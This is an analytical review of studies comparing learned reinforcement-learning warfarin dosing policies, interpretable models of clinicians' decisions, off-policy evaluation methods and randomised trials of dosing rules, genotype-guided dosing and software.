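Petch and colleagues also split a patient's record at every stroke, major bleed, hospital stay or gap of more than 90 days. Their policy is for routine outpatient care, so they didn't want it to learn from doses clinicians gave in an emergency.

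### Choosing among doses that clinicians had given

A second network limits the policy to dose changes that clinicians had made for similar patients. If $G(o \mid s)$ is its estimate of how often they made change $o$ in state $s$, the policy may choose $o$ only when

$$\frac{G(o \mid s)}{\max_{o'} G(o' \mid s)} > \tau$$

In the 2022 version, $\tau$ was 0.2. Suppose clinicians cut the dose by 10% to 20% for half of the patients with an INR of 4.5, and raised it for 2% of them. The ratio for raising the dose is 0.04, which is below 0.2, so the policy can't choose it. Fatemi and colleagues found that a similar method without this limit overestimated its future rewards by nearly ten times as much as the method with it.

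The limit should prevent mistakes like giving more warfarin to simulated patients with dangerously high INRs, as the Oxford policy did. But it also keeps the policy close to existing practice, so the policy can't learn the best response to an INR if clinicians hardly ever try that response.

At low INRs, the learned policy recommended large dose changes more often than clinicians made them. When the INR was below 1.5, the policy recommended a change of more than 20% in 63% of cases, whereas clinicians increased the dose by that much in 36% and left it unchanged in 32%. When the INR was above 3.5, the policy recommended a change of more than 20% in 20% of cases, and clinicians reduced the dose by that much in 28%. The threshold rule never changes the regular dose by more than 15%.

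Some of the policy's recommendations looked wrong for the patient's INR. Petch and colleagues had to review these cases by hand to find that clinicians had briefly stopped warfarin and then restarted it, for instance around emergency surgery. Anyone can work out what the threshold rule would recommend for such a patient, but the researchers had to search through the network's output to see what it recommended.

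### Comparing centres by how they dosed

Off-policy evaluation usually gives extra weight to patients whose clinicians did what the new policy would have done. Over a long series of doses, few clinicians match the policy every time. The RE-LY records had about 29 INRs each. If clinicians matched the policy independently at each visit with 80% probability, they would match it at all 29 visits in about 18 of the 11,539 records.

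These estimates can be badly wrong even for a single decision. In *Optimizing Warfarin Dosing Using Contextual Bandit*, Huang, Downs and Rahmani (2024) checked such estimates using data on 5,700 patients whose correct dose was known. One policy chose correctly between a low, medium and high dose for 62% of patients. Two evaluation methods came within a percentage point of this figure, but a third, which reweights the patients, gave 33%.

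Petch and colleagues instead used a method that Van Spall and colleagues had applied to the RE-LY trial in 2012. It compares medical centres:

1. At each visit, the team worked out the dose that the policy would have recommended and compared it with the dose the clinician gave.
2. They averaged these comparisons to get a level of agreement for each of the 903 centres.
3. They tested whether patients at centres with more agreement had a higher TTR. A regression allowed for differences between patients (such as age, weight, smoking and other illnesses), types of centre and countries.
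4. They did the same for the time until a patient's first stroke, other travelling clot or major bleed, counting only the doses given before that event.

The method works only if centres differ in their dosing habits, and there is evidence that they do. *Examining warfarin dosing decisions to improve anticoagulation management* compared clinicians' decisions at 2,711 appointments in five US veterans' clinics with a dosing algorithm's recommendations. Clinicians departed from the algorithm at 45% of appointments, and each clinic did so in its own consistent way. For example, some were more likely to depart from it through one-off changes, such as an extra dose for a day.

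Comparing centres also avoids a problem with comparing individual patients. A clinician may depart from a rule because a patient is unusually hard to treat, which would make the rule look better than it is.

### A near tie

The table shows how outcomes differed with each additional 10 percentage points of agreement, for example 70% instead of 60%. A hazard ratio of 0.89 means that events occurred at an 11% lower rate.

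| Policy | Increase in TTR (95% interval) | Hazard ratio for strokes, clots and major bleeds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, from INRs and doses | 6.78 points (6.29 to 7.28) | 0.89 (0.81 to 0.98) |
| Learned, with clinical features added | 6.49 points | about 0.93 |
| Threshold rule | 6.10 points (5.67 to 6.54) | 0.90 (0.83 to 0.98) |

For the first row, the article gives the reduction in events as 11% in most places but as 10% when it compares the two learned policies. The upper end of the interval is 1.00 in the abstract but 0.98 in the results. The reported p-value of 0.015 fits 0.98 better.

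None of this changes the comparison, since the learned policy and the rule are only one percentage point apart on events. Other choices in the analysis make a bigger difference. When Van Spall and colleagues studied RE-LY's own dosing algorithm in nearly the same patients, they found that events fell by 8%, rather than 10%, for each 10% more agreement. Their TTR result was almost identical, at 6.12 points.

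Adding age, ethnicity, other drugs and further clinical features made the learned policy do slightly worse on both measures. Petch and colleagues think the network probably overfitted, learning links between patients' characteristics and their INRs that didn't hold in the fourth trial, RE-LY. The patients in that trial did differ from those in the others. For example, only 5% lived in Latin America, compared with 13% to 19% in the other trials.

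The features may also have been the wrong ones. In the 2022 version, the list of other drugs came from the day the patient joined the trial. Someone who had taken amiodarone all along would already be on a lower warfarin dose, so its effect could be detected from the dose without the list. If someone started amiodarone a year later, the data would not show it. If the 2024 version used the same list, it lacked the drug changes that a clinician most needs to know about. The result is therefore evidence against adding a patient's fixed characteristics, but only weak evidence against adding information about changes during treatment.

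We also can't tell from it how much a patient's earlier INRs and doses help, because both learned policies used them and Petch and colleagues didn't train a network on the current INR alone.

The paper concludes that the learned policy offers a relatively small improvement, and that readers should recognise "just how effective a well-researched, interpretable rule-based algorithm" can be.

### Whether the dosing caused the difference

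Centres that dosed more like the rule had better results, but their dosing may not have caused them. Agreement with the rule is easier when patients are stable. At the veterans' clinics, 78% of the decisions that departed from the algorithm followed an out-of-range INR.

Suppose clinicians everywhere follow the rule at 90% of visits when the INR is in range and at 50% when it isn't. A centre whose patients are in range at 70% of visits will have 78% agreement with the rule, and one whose patients are in range at 50% of visits will have 70%. The first centre has more agreement and better control, even though clinicians at both respond to any given INR in the same way. The differences between the centres could come entirely from diet, missed tablets or illness, and the regression had no direct measure of these.

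Petch and colleagues defined two deliberately poor policies that could have helped to check for this. One never changes the dose, and the other changes it at random. If agreement with the never-change policy had also been associated with a higher TTR, stable patients would have been a likely explanation. The article's results include no numbers for either policy.

They did check whether centres with good dosing simply gave better care in general. RE-LY also treated patients with dabigatran, which needs no INR tests or dose adjustment. If better general care explained the lower rate of strokes and bleeds, dabigatran patients at the same centres should have benefited too. Among 9,467 of these patients, there was no clear association with agreement in warfarin dosing at their centre (hazard ratio 0.96 for each 10% more agreement, interval 0.90 to 1.02).

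This check is clever but not conclusive. The best estimate for dabigatran is still a 4% reduction, about a third of that in warfarin patients. A rough calculation from the two intervals suggests that chance could easily produce a difference this large between the drugs. The check also doesn't rule out the problem of stable patients. A steady diet helps people on warfarin stay in range, which should reduce their strokes and bleeds, but it would make little difference to people on dabigatran.

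### Two different yardsticks

Even if better dosing caused the whole improvement, we couldn't tell from 6.78 and 6.10 which policy was better. Each is the gain for 10% more agreement with that policy, and centres may vary more in their agreement with one than with the other. If agreement ranged from 50% to 70% for the learned policy and from 50% to 72% for the rule, the predicted gap in TTR between the centres with the lowest and highest agreement would be 13.6 points for the learned policy and 13.4 for the rule.

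Agreement may also mean something slightly different for the two policies. The learned policy recommends a band, such as an increase of 10% to 20%, while the rule gives an exact figure. An increase of 18% falls within the band but is above the rule's 10% or 15%.

It is fairer to compare the share of the variation in TTR between centres that each kind of agreement accounts for, because that share doesn't depend on the units. Before the adjustments for patients and countries, agreement with the learned policy accounted for 56% of the variation and agreement with the rule for 53%, which is also close to a tie.

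RE-LY may have favoured the rule slightly. The trial gave its centres the dosing algorithm that the rule comes from, although Van Spall and colleagues couldn't verify whether clinicians used it. Centres that followed its dosing instructions may also have been careful in other ways, such as calling patients back promptly after a bad result.

### How a later review used the result

*Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* (Fülöp, Tóth and colleagues, 2025) lists the 6.78 points among its evidence that machine learning consistently outperforms traditional dosing. But the threshold rule is a traditional method, and it did almost as well as the learned policy. The review also wrongly describes the policy as a support vector machine.

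Fülöp and colleagues calculate that 91 patients would need a year of dosing by machine learning to prevent one stroke, clot or major bleed. They assume that 10% of patients have such an event each year. They also treat the hazard ratio of 0.89 as the effect of using the policy, although it compares centres whose agreement with the policy differs by 10%. The same calculation for the threshold rule gives 100 patients. RE-LY's warfarin patients had only about four such events per 100 patients a year, and at that rate both figures would be above 200.

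Petch and colleagues put their policy online as a public tool for demonstration and validation, and called for a randomised trial before clinics adopt it. No later validation or trial of it seems to have appeared by December 2026. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies, of which only three had tested a policy prospectively in people, and the warfarin study was not one of the three.

### Why the advantage was larger in simulation

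In the Iowa simulator, the learned policy's TTR was 16 percentage points higher than that of the better conventional protocol. In the RE-LY records, a 10% increase in agreement with the learned policy was associated with a TTR gain 0.68 points larger than the same increase in agreement with the threshold rule. If this difference were causal, a centre that raised its agreement by 30% would gain only about two points more with the learned policy than with the rule.

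Differences between the patients explain part of the gap. The Iowa trial covered the first 90 days of treatment, whereas Petch and colleagues excluded the start of treatment, and 68% of the RE-LY patients had taken warfarin or a similar drug before. The learned policy's advantage was only about 7 points for simulated patients with normal sensitivity to warfarin.

The simulator probably helped too, since the 2023 policy from Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues no longer performed best when tested on a different model of warfarin. Real patients also catch infections and forget tablets, and no policy can predict the effect on the INR from past tests.

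Other warfarin models have lost much of their advantage on patients from elsewhere. Fülöp and colleagues describe one whose dose predictions had an average error of 1.0 mg a day on data like those used to build it, compared with 1.3 mg for physicians. On outside data, the average error was 1.8 mg for both. *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* (2026) describes a network trained to predict hospital patients' INRs from the previous four days of tests and doses. At an outside hospital, it was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 81.9% for medical experts.

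However, the comparison of centres could also miss a real advantage, because it can only evaluate dosing that some centres practised. Suppose the best response to an INR of 1.4 were a 40% dose increase followed by a test three days later. If no centre did this, none would have high agreement with a policy that recommended it, and the comparison wouldn't detect the policy's benefit. The learned policy was likewise trained only on dosing that centres practised, whereas the Iowa policy could try anything.

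The 16-point advantage is probably the more misleading of the two results, because so much of it may depend on the simulator. The two studies also used different conventional rules. Running the RE-LY rule in the Iowa simulator, on patients who were already stable and had a test every three or four weeks, would show how much of the gap comes from the patients and the choice of rule.

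## Other patient records: how much history an interpretable model needs

The warfarin records can't show how much a patient's history adds. Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024), in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, tested this on four other clinical decisions, using eight versions of each patient's record. The decisions were:

- whether to order a brain scan for suspected Alzheimer's disease (1,605 patients)
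- which class of drug to give for rheumatoid arthritis (4,391 patients)
- how much fluid and vasopressor to give in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection (20,932 patients)
- how much fluid and sedative to give intensive care patients with chronic lung disease (7,977 patients)

### Two ways to shorten a record

A simple model needs a fixed number of inputs, but a patient's record grows with every visit. Two ways to reduce the record to a fixed size are truncation, which keeps only the last few visits, and aggregation, which keeps one figure for each kind of information, such as a total, an average or the highest value so far.

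Matsson and colleagues illustrate both with an invented arthritis patient. CDAI is a disease activity score, and a value above 10 means at least moderate activity. Methotrexate is a conventional arthritis drug, and TNF inhibitors are newer drugs that block an inflammatory protein.

| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 | Visit 5 | Aggregate (highest, or ever) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAI | 4.7 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 10.5 |
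| Cancer | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Methotrexate since last visit | n/a | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TNF inhibitor since last visit | n/a | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Truncation to three visits keeps visits 3 to 5 and drops the patient's first course of a TNF inhibitor, taken without methotrexate, during which disease activity more than doubled. The aggregates keep the peak of 10.5 and the fact that the patient has had a TNF inhibitor, but not the order of events, so a doctor who saw only the last column couldn't tell that the peak came during that first course.

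The warfarin networks truncated the patient's history to the last two INRs and the last dose. An aggregate for warfarin might be the number of INRs above 3 in the past year. A clinic could add either kind of information to a written dosing table.

### How well each version predicts what clinicians did

Matsson and colleagues scored each model by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of a scan to a randomly chosen visit at which clinicians ordered one than to a randomly chosen visit at which they didn't. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

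For example, a model might put the probability of a scan at 60% and 30% for two patients who had one, and at 40% and 10% for two who didn't. There are four ways to pair a patient who had a scan with one who didn't, and the model gives the patient who had the scan the higher probability in three of them, so its AUROC is 75%.

These scores measure how well a model predicts what clinicians did, not whether patients did better. A model that predicted clinicians perfectly would also reproduce all their mistakes. The scores also don't measure the value of information that clinicians never used. For example, knowing a warfarin patient's genotype might improve dosing, but it would do little to help predict the choices of clinicians who hadn't tested for it.

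The table gives the AUROC of logistic regression, which calculates a probability from a weighted sum of its inputs. The last row is for a recurrent neural network, which processes the whole record in order. The aggregates here are totals.

| Information used | Alzheimer's scans | Arthritis | Sepsis | Lung disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observations | 56.2 | 61.7 | 82.1 | 77.9 |
| Last treatment | 53.9 | 94.7 | 88.0 | 92.9 |
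| Aggregates | 64.4 | 90.5 | 84.6 | 91.1 |
| Current observations and last treatment | 56.8 | 95.6 | 91.3 | 94.0 |
| The same, plus aggregates | 65.3 | 96.1 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| The same, plus one more past visit | 65.6 | 96.0 | 92.2 | 94.7 |
| The same, plus two more past visits | 65.4 | 96.0 | 92.3 | 94.7 |
| Whole history (recurrent network) | 68.0 | 96.8 | 95.7 | 96.5 |

In sepsis, adding the last treatment to the current observations raised the score from 82.1 to 91.3. Adding aggregates then raised it to 91.9, and adding two more past visits raised it to 92.3. Similarly, in simulated warfarin patients, a longer history of INRs and doses improved dosing only marginally.

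In sepsis, the recurrent network still beat the best regression by 3.4 points, but almost all of that gap comes from the form of the model rather than the older history. An ordinary neural network with the same inputs as the regression scored 95.5, nearly matching the recurrent network. The regression did worse because it adds up its inputs and so misses combinations of them that matter. In arthritis, the form of the model made little difference. With the longest of the shortened histories, a decision tree scored 96.4 and the ordinary neural network 96.7.

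Matsson and colleagues conclude that interpretable models can match black boxes on all four tasks. For sepsis, this depends on what counts as interpretable. Their best interpretable model for sepsis, which scored 94.9, was a prototype network, which compares a patient with a small set of real past patients and predicts similar treatment. A doctor can look up those past patients, but she can't read how the neural network calculates their similarity to the current one. The best model she could read in full was a decision tree, which scored 92.6 with totals as the aggregates.

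Using the whole history didn't guarantee a good score either. A recurrent decision tree, also meant to be interpretable, scored 77.0 in sepsis, below a regression that used only current observations.

The kind of aggregate mattered most for Alzheimer's scans. Regression that also used current observations and the last treatment scored 65.3 with totals, 57.2 with highest values and 56.5 with averages. A total grows with every visit, so it roughly indicates how long doctors have followed the patient, which may explain the higher score.

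### Where the averages mislead

In arthritis, a model using only the last treatment scored 94.7, mainly because most patients stay on the same drug. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, Matsson (2025) fitted a tree to predict changes of treatment, which occurred at only 11% of the visits in his data. A model that always predicted "no change" would be right at the other 89% but useless to a doctor deciding whether to switch.

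The last treatment is also a poor guide early in care. At the first decision in sepsis there is no earlier treatment, so Matsson and colleagues entered zero for everyone, and a model that uses only the last treatment can't tell patients apart. Late in care, once many patients have stabilised and doctors tend to repeat the previous treatment, the same model predicts almost as well as one that uses the whole history.

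Regression also performs less well on unstable patients. Matsson and colleagues grouped sepsis patients by how fast their National Early Warning Score, a standard measure of illness severity, was rising or falling. The table shows how far regression's AUROC fell below the prototype network's, as a percentage.

| Information used by the regression | Score falling fast | Two steadier groups | Score rising fast |
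|---|---|---|---|
| Last treatment | 10.5% | 7.1% and 6.7% | 9.2% |
| Current observations and last treatment | 3.6% | 3.9% and 4.0% | 3.2% |
| The same, plus aggregates and two more past visits | 2.3% | 2.9% and 2.9% | 2.1% |

When regression used only the last treatment, it did worst in the patients whose condition was changing fastest. Adding current observations removed that disadvantage, and adding older history then improved performance by about one percentage point in every group. So current observations helped the unstable patients much more than a longer record did.

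Simple models also lose accuracy on rare treatments. When arthritis patients switched drugs, a regression on current observations and the last treatment usually made the same prediction as the recurrent network. But the regression tended to confuse an uncommon combination therapy with more common ones.

An interpretable model may still be too large to understand as a whole. Matsson and colleagues trained 500 decision trees on each of four versions of the arthritis record and tested them at visits where treatment changed. The trees that scored close to the best had about 30 leaves, the end points that each give a prediction. A doctor could follow one patient's path through such a tree, because the paths are short, but would struggle to remember the whole policy. The tree could therefore help with single decisions but might not work as a guideline for staff to learn.

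Part of that length is avoidable, because a single arthritis tree splits first on the previous drug and then repeats many of the same splits under each drug. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025) used separate trees for the first treatment, for whether to switch later, and for what to switch to. This raised the AUROC from 92.0 to 94.9, compared with 91.8 for a recurrent network. In the version in Matsson's thesis, the tree for whether to switch has eight leaves and the tree for what to switch to has four. Separate trees didn't help in sepsis, where doctors adjust doses continually and there is no clear moment of switching.

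### Estimating a new policy's results from old records

Models of clinicians' behaviour have a further use, because the most common kind of off-policy evaluation depends on them. It reweights past patients so that, on average, their treatment resembles what the new policy would have given. The weight of patient $i$ is

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\hat{\mu}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient got at visit $t$, and $\hat{\mu}(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the estimated probability that clinicians would. The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes.

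Suppose 100 patients have an INR of 1.7. Clinicians raised the dose for 20 of them, and 16 of those were in range at the next test. They left the dose unchanged for the other 80, and 40 of those were in range at the next test. A new policy would raise the dose for 60% of such patients.

| What clinicians did | Patients | In range next time | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the dose | 20 | 16 | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 |
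| Left it alone | 80 | 40 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 |

The weighted share in range is $(3 \times 16 + 0.5 \times 40) / (3 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 80) = 68\%$, compared with 56% under the clinicians.

Uneven weights make an estimate less reliable, because it depends heavily on a few patients. The effective sample size expresses this as a number of equally weighted patients:

$$\text{effective sample size} = \frac{(\text{sum of the weights})^2}{\text{sum of the squared weights}}$$

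Here the effective sample size is $100^2 / 200 = 50$, so the reweighting effectively discards half the data. In a series of decisions, the weights multiply. If the same patients faced five such decisions, with clinicians choosing independently each time, the effective sample size would be about 3.

The effective sample size can be this small with real data. Matsson used reinforcement learning to derive a policy for treating arthritis and evaluated it on an average of 779 patients, but the effective sample size was 3.

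The method also assumes that clinicians sometimes gave the treatments the new policy would choose, and that the record includes everything that affected both their choice and the outcome. Researchers can partly check the first assumption, but no statistical test can confirm the second. In the example, clinicians may have raised the dose mainly for patients they knew had taken every tablet. Those patients might have come into range more often on any dose, and the 68% would then be too high.

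### Why a coarse history makes the estimate noisier

Each weight is calculated by dividing by the estimated probability of what clinicians did, so a poor model of clinicians distorts the weights. AUROC doesn't fully test for this. A model that halved every probability would rank patients just as well, and so have the same AUROC, but it would double the weights.

Leaving out history has a subtler effect. Suppose that at each visit a drug has worked for half of patients, and clinicians continue it in 90% of cases if it has worked and in 10% if it hasn't. If the new policy is identical to what clinicians already do, every weight should be 1.

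A model that leaves out whether the drug worked estimates a 50% chance of continuing for everyone. Each visit with the usual choice then multiplies a patient's weight by $0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8$, and each visit with the unusual choice multiplies it by $0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2$. After ten visits, a patient who always got the usual choice has a weight of 357, and one who got the unusual choice twice has a weight of 4.4. If visits are independent, the effective sample size falls to about 44% of the patients, even though the policy being evaluated is the same as the one that produced the data.

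Matsson and colleagues found signs of this in the arthritis records. For each patient, they multiplied the inverse probabilities of the treatments received over up to ten visits. The typical product grew much faster when the model used only the last treatment, with or without current observations, than when it used a fuller history. Aggregates that add only half a point of AUROC can still matter, because the small errors they remove would otherwise multiply from visit to visit.

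A larger dataset would reduce the noise. It wouldn't correct the bias that arises if the missing history also affects the outcome.

### Choosing among clinicians' usual treatments

One way to get a reliable estimate is to design a policy that stays close to what clinicians already do. Matsson, Rao and colleagues start from their trees, which sort patients into groups that clinicians treat alike, and build a policy from the most frequent treatments in each group. Suppose clinicians give one group drug A 50% of the time, drug B 30% and drug C 20%. The simplest policy always recommends A. A looser version keeps A and B in their existing proportions, recommending A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. A third version recommends whichever of the most frequent treatments had the best average outcome in that group.

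They compared these policies with several reinforcement learning policies and with random treatment. The table shows the policies' rewards converted to average CDAI for arthritis, where lower is better, and to survival for sepsis.

| Policy | Arthritis: average CDAI | Arthritis: effective sample | Sepsis: survival | Sepsis: effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 11.1 | 779 | 86% | 2,297 |
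| Most frequent treatment | 9.3 | 406 | 87% | 64 |
| Three most frequent | 10.5 | 639 | 88% | 629 |
| Best outcome among the three | 6.8 | 17 | 93% | 7 |
| Deep Q-learning | 10.0 | 5 | 95% | 2 |
| Random treatment | 8.3 | 1.3 | 99% | 1.6 |

Random treatment has the highest estimated survival in sepsis, but this estimate is not credible because it rests on the equivalent of fewer than two patients, who happened to survive. The 95% estimate for deep Q-learning is little more reliable. Choosing a policy by estimated survival alone would therefore favor the policies with the least evidence.

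The most frequent treatment has much better support in arthritis, where it appears to lower disease activity by 1.8 points. But in the tree in Matsson's thesis, switching is more likely than staying in only one of the eight groups, which covers 1% of visits, so always choosing the most frequent option would mean continuing the current treatment almost every time. It would even leave patients untreated if they were on no arthritis drug and their disease was still active, since only 44% of them started one.

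A doctor would immediately reject that last recommendation. It also suggests another reason for the good result. Patients stay on a drug when it works, so the records that match the policy may come disproportionately from people who were doing well anyway. The model adjusts for disease activity and other recorded factors, but it may not account for everything doctors and patients knew. Centres that followed the warfarin threshold rule may have looked better for a similar reason.

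When Matsson and colleagues raised the chance of switching in every group, the estimated disease activity fell for most versions of the policy, although the estimates became much noisier. This is hard to reconcile with the first result, because a policy of mostly staying and a policy of switching more can't easily both be better than current practice for the same patients.

### Advising only where clinicians disagree

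The intensive care policy for low blood pressure, which makes its own recommendations for just 19 groups of patients, limits its departures from practice in another way. Zhang and colleagues looked for decision points, meaning moments when clinicians had treated similar patients differently. They found them in four steps:

1. A computer learned which of the patients' characteristics best predicted treatment, and used them to measure how similar any two patients were at a given hour.
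2. For each hour with low blood pressure, it found the most similar cases in the records. A treatment counted as a real option if at least 20 similar patients had received it, and an hour with two or more options was a decision point.
3. It sorted the decision points into groups, and split any group in which the patients on different treatments differed too much.
4. It chose the treatment with the best expected results for each group.

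This reduced 102,844 hourly records to the 19 groups. The third step matters because a group that mixed very ill patients with milder cases could make the treatment for the very ill look harmful. The team also split groups that patients often left and re-entered within three hours. Otherwise, the algorithm could have learned to keep patients returning to the same group, which would delay a death in its calculations without preventing it.

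This policy uses recent treatment as its patient history. Its 123 starting variables included the amounts of fluid and vasopressor each patient had already received. The clinicians who reviewed the policy needed these amounts to notice that it recommended more fluid for patients who had already had a lot.

Outside the decision points, the policy copies clinicians, so those hours don't affect the weights. The effective sample sizes were 705 to 785 out of 1,000, compared with a few hundred at most in other recent work on the same data. On a scale where 0 is best, current practice scored −0.67 and the three versions of the policy scored between −0.48 and −0.30. The effective sample sizes are large enough to make these scores at least worth discussing, although hidden differences between patients could still explain them.

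Having few groups also let clinicians improve the policy. An earlier version, in *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), had 33 groups. Clinicians' comments during development led the team to add characteristics and focus on patients whose average arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg.

In one of the 19 groups, patients had only borderline low blood pressure and their other measurements looked unremarkable. Clinicians tended to give them vasopressors, while two of the three versions of the policy recommended no treatment. The clinicians may have been reacting to blood pressure alone. This disagreement raises the question of whether waiting is safe, which a trial could test.

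A doctor can read the policy's 19 recommendations in a few minutes, but placing a new patient in the right group by hand means comparing dozens of measurements with the records. Zhang and colleagues expect experts to turn the recommendations they accept into guidelines that work without a computer at the bedside. That would require simpler definitions of the groups, and someone would have to evaluate the simplified policy.

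Warfarin has decision points too. In the RE-LY records, when the INR was below 1.5, some clinicians increased the dose substantially and others left it unchanged. A policy could give advice in these cases and leave in-range patients to the usual rule. But some of those clinicians may have had good reasons that the data don't include, such as a few missed tablets. Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they read the notes of 50 patients whose doctors had departed from the researchers' policy. The notes gave general plans, such as reducing vasopressors as tolerated, but no reasons for the particular treatments.

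## Randomised trials: simple rules against better-informed dosing

Randomised trials assign each patient's dosing method by chance, so doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment can't distort the comparison. But most researchers have compared new methods with doctors' usual practice instead of a written rule.

### A short warfarin rule against a computer program

*Randomised comparison of a simple warfarin dosing algorithm versus a computerised anticoagulation management system* (Nieuwlaat, Hubers and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial at a hospital clinic that was about to switch from a simple written algorithm for dosing warfarin to DAWN AC, a widely used commercial dosing program. The trial randomly assigned 541 patients to the program and 527 to the algorithm, and followed them for a median of 159 days. Average time in therapeutic range (TTR) was 71.0% with the program and 71.9%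 with the algorithm.

The team wanted to show that the program was non-inferior, meaning no more than 4.5 percentage points of TTR (about 16 days a year) worse than the algorithm, a margin they chose in advance. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 1.4 points in the program's favour to 4.1 points against it, so the program met this criterion.

For a clinic that wants to keep a short rule, the other end of the interval matters more. It suggests that the clinic would lose at most 1.4 points of TTR, or five days a year, by doing without the program. (The interval isn't centred on the difference of 0.9 points, perhaps because of a statistical adjustment. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the largest likely loss at 1.9 points.)

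An earlier abstract by the same team, *Randomized Comparison of the DAWN AC Computer Program and a Simple Manual Nomogram* (2011), reports that patients in both groups had a test every 21 days on average, so a difference in testing frequency wasn't hiding an advantage for either method. A quarter of the patients had prosthetic heart valves, whereas Petch and colleagues' data included nobody with a mechanical valve. The team had randomised 1,298 patients, 230 more than in the final analysis. Such losses could bias the result if badly controlled patients left one group more often, but the two groups stayed nearly equal in size.

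DAWN AC is conventional software and doesn't use reinforcement learning, so a learned policy might do better or worse than it did.

### Why the comparator matters

DAWN AC looks better when compared with staff. In Poller, Keown and colleagues (2009), *A multicentre randomised assessment of the DAWN AC computer-assisted oral anticoagulant dosage program*, patients were in range 66.8% of the time with the program and 63.4% of the time when experienced staff chose the doses. Relias Media's *Computers beat out staff* describes a 1998 trial with a larger gap, 63% with computerised dosing and 53% without it. These two trials alone do not show that good dosing needs a computer.

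The improvement over usual care has two parts:

$$\text{program} - \text{usual care} = (\text{program} - \text{rule}) + (\text{rule} - \text{usual care})$$

A dosing program's advantage over staff combines what the program adds to a simple rule with the benefit of following a sound rule consistently, which a clinic could get from a printed table. A trial that measures only the total can't show how large either part is. If the 2009 and 2012 results both held in a single clinic, DAWN AC would beat the staff by 3.4 points, but the written algorithm would beat them by 4.3. These figures only illustrate the problem, because the two trials had different patients and clinics.

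Petch and colleagues say they tested a threshold rule alongside their learned policy because comparing a policy only with what clinicians did can make it look better than it is.

### A model that adapts to each patient's history

Few trials have tested whether using a patient's own history improves dosing. Nielsen, Lundbye-Christensen and colleagues tested this in 191 Danish patients who managed their own warfarin (*Using a personalized decision support algorithm for dosing in warfarin treatment*, 2017). About once a week, the patients entered the tablets they had taken and any new INR into a website, which suggested a dose for the following week.

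Each patient used a website that suggested warfarin doses by two methods, for three months each, in random order and without knowing which was in use. One method used a model that starts with average values for how people respond to warfarin and adjusts them as the patient's doses and INRs come in. The other suggested the previous week's dose.

Time in therapeutic range was 81.6% with the model and 80.9% without it, a difference of 0.7 percentage points (interval −2.9 to 4.3). The INR fluctuated more from test to test when the model suggested the doses.

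Repeating last week's dose is the never-change policy that Petch and colleagues defined as deliberately poor. It did well here because the patients were free to ignore it. They measured their INR about every eight days and could call the clinic for advice. They were also already using their history, because their training had taught them to wait for a clear trend before changing the dose, so that the INR wouldn't swing back and forth.

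The patients also seem to have found some of the model's dose changes too large. They took more warfarin than the model recommended in 22% of cases where the INR had risen well above the range, and less in 28% of cases where it had fallen half a point below target. So the trial is good evidence that this model added little to the judgement of trained patients with excellent control. It is weaker evidence about patients who follow a rule that uses only the current INR, because nobody in the trial followed such a rule.

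### Genes as extra information

Genotype is easier to study than patient history because a trial can add it to a dosing formula and leave everything else the same. Most of these trials used genotype only for the first few days, before doctors could see how a patient responded to warfarin.

Two large trials published in 2013 seemed to contradict each other. One was the European trial EU-PACT, reported in *A Randomized Trial of Genotype-Guided Dosing of Warfarin* (Pirmohamed, Burnside and colleagues, 2013). For the first five days, 227 patients got doses from a formula that included their genes. Another 228 got standard starting doses of 10 mg on the first day and 5 mg on each of the next two, or 5 mg on all three days if they were over 75 (American College of Cardiology, *European Pharmacogenetics of Anticoagulant Therapy–Warfarin*, 2014). Doctors then treated both groups as they normally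 would. Over 12 weeks, TTR was 7 percentage points higher in the genotype group, and fewer patients in that group had an INR of 4 or more (27% compared with 37%).

*A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing* (Kimmel, French and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of COAG, an American trial of 1,015 patients at 18 centres. Both groups' doses came from formulas that used clinical facts such as age, body size, smoking and amiodarone use, and one group's formula also used genotype. Capsules hid the dose from patients and doctors for four weeks. After the first five days, the same INR led to the same percentage change in dose in both groups. Using genotype made no difference to the average TTR.

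| Trial | Starting doses without genotype | TTR with genotype | TTR without genotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-PACT | Standard doses that depended only on age | 67.4% | 60.3% |
| COAG, all patients | Formula using clinical facts | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| COAG, Black patients | Formula using clinical facts | 35.2% | 43.5% |
| COAG, other patients | Formula using clinical facts | 48.8% | 46.1% |

(TTR was lower in COAG partly because the trial covered only the first four weeks, when many patients are still far from the right dose.)

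The control groups are one possible reason for the different results. Kimmel (2015) points out in a later review, *Warfarin pharmacogenomics*, that the EU-PACT formula used clinical facts as well as genes, while the trial's control group had a relatively fixed starting dose. The formula would give a small, elderly patient a lower dose whatever her genes were. The 7 points therefore measure the combined value of genes and clinical facts. Kimmel and colleagues make the same point about any comparison between genotype-based dosing and a fixed starting dose.

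### When an extra input makes dosing worse

Ancestry is another possible reason. About 99% of the patients in EU-PACT were white, while 27% of those in COAG were Black. Among Black patients in COAG, using genotype lowered TTR by 8.3 points (interval 2.0 to 15.0). Among the other patients it raised TTR by 2.8 points, although the interval (−1.0 to 6.6) includes zero. The overall result of almost exactly zero is an average of these two effects.

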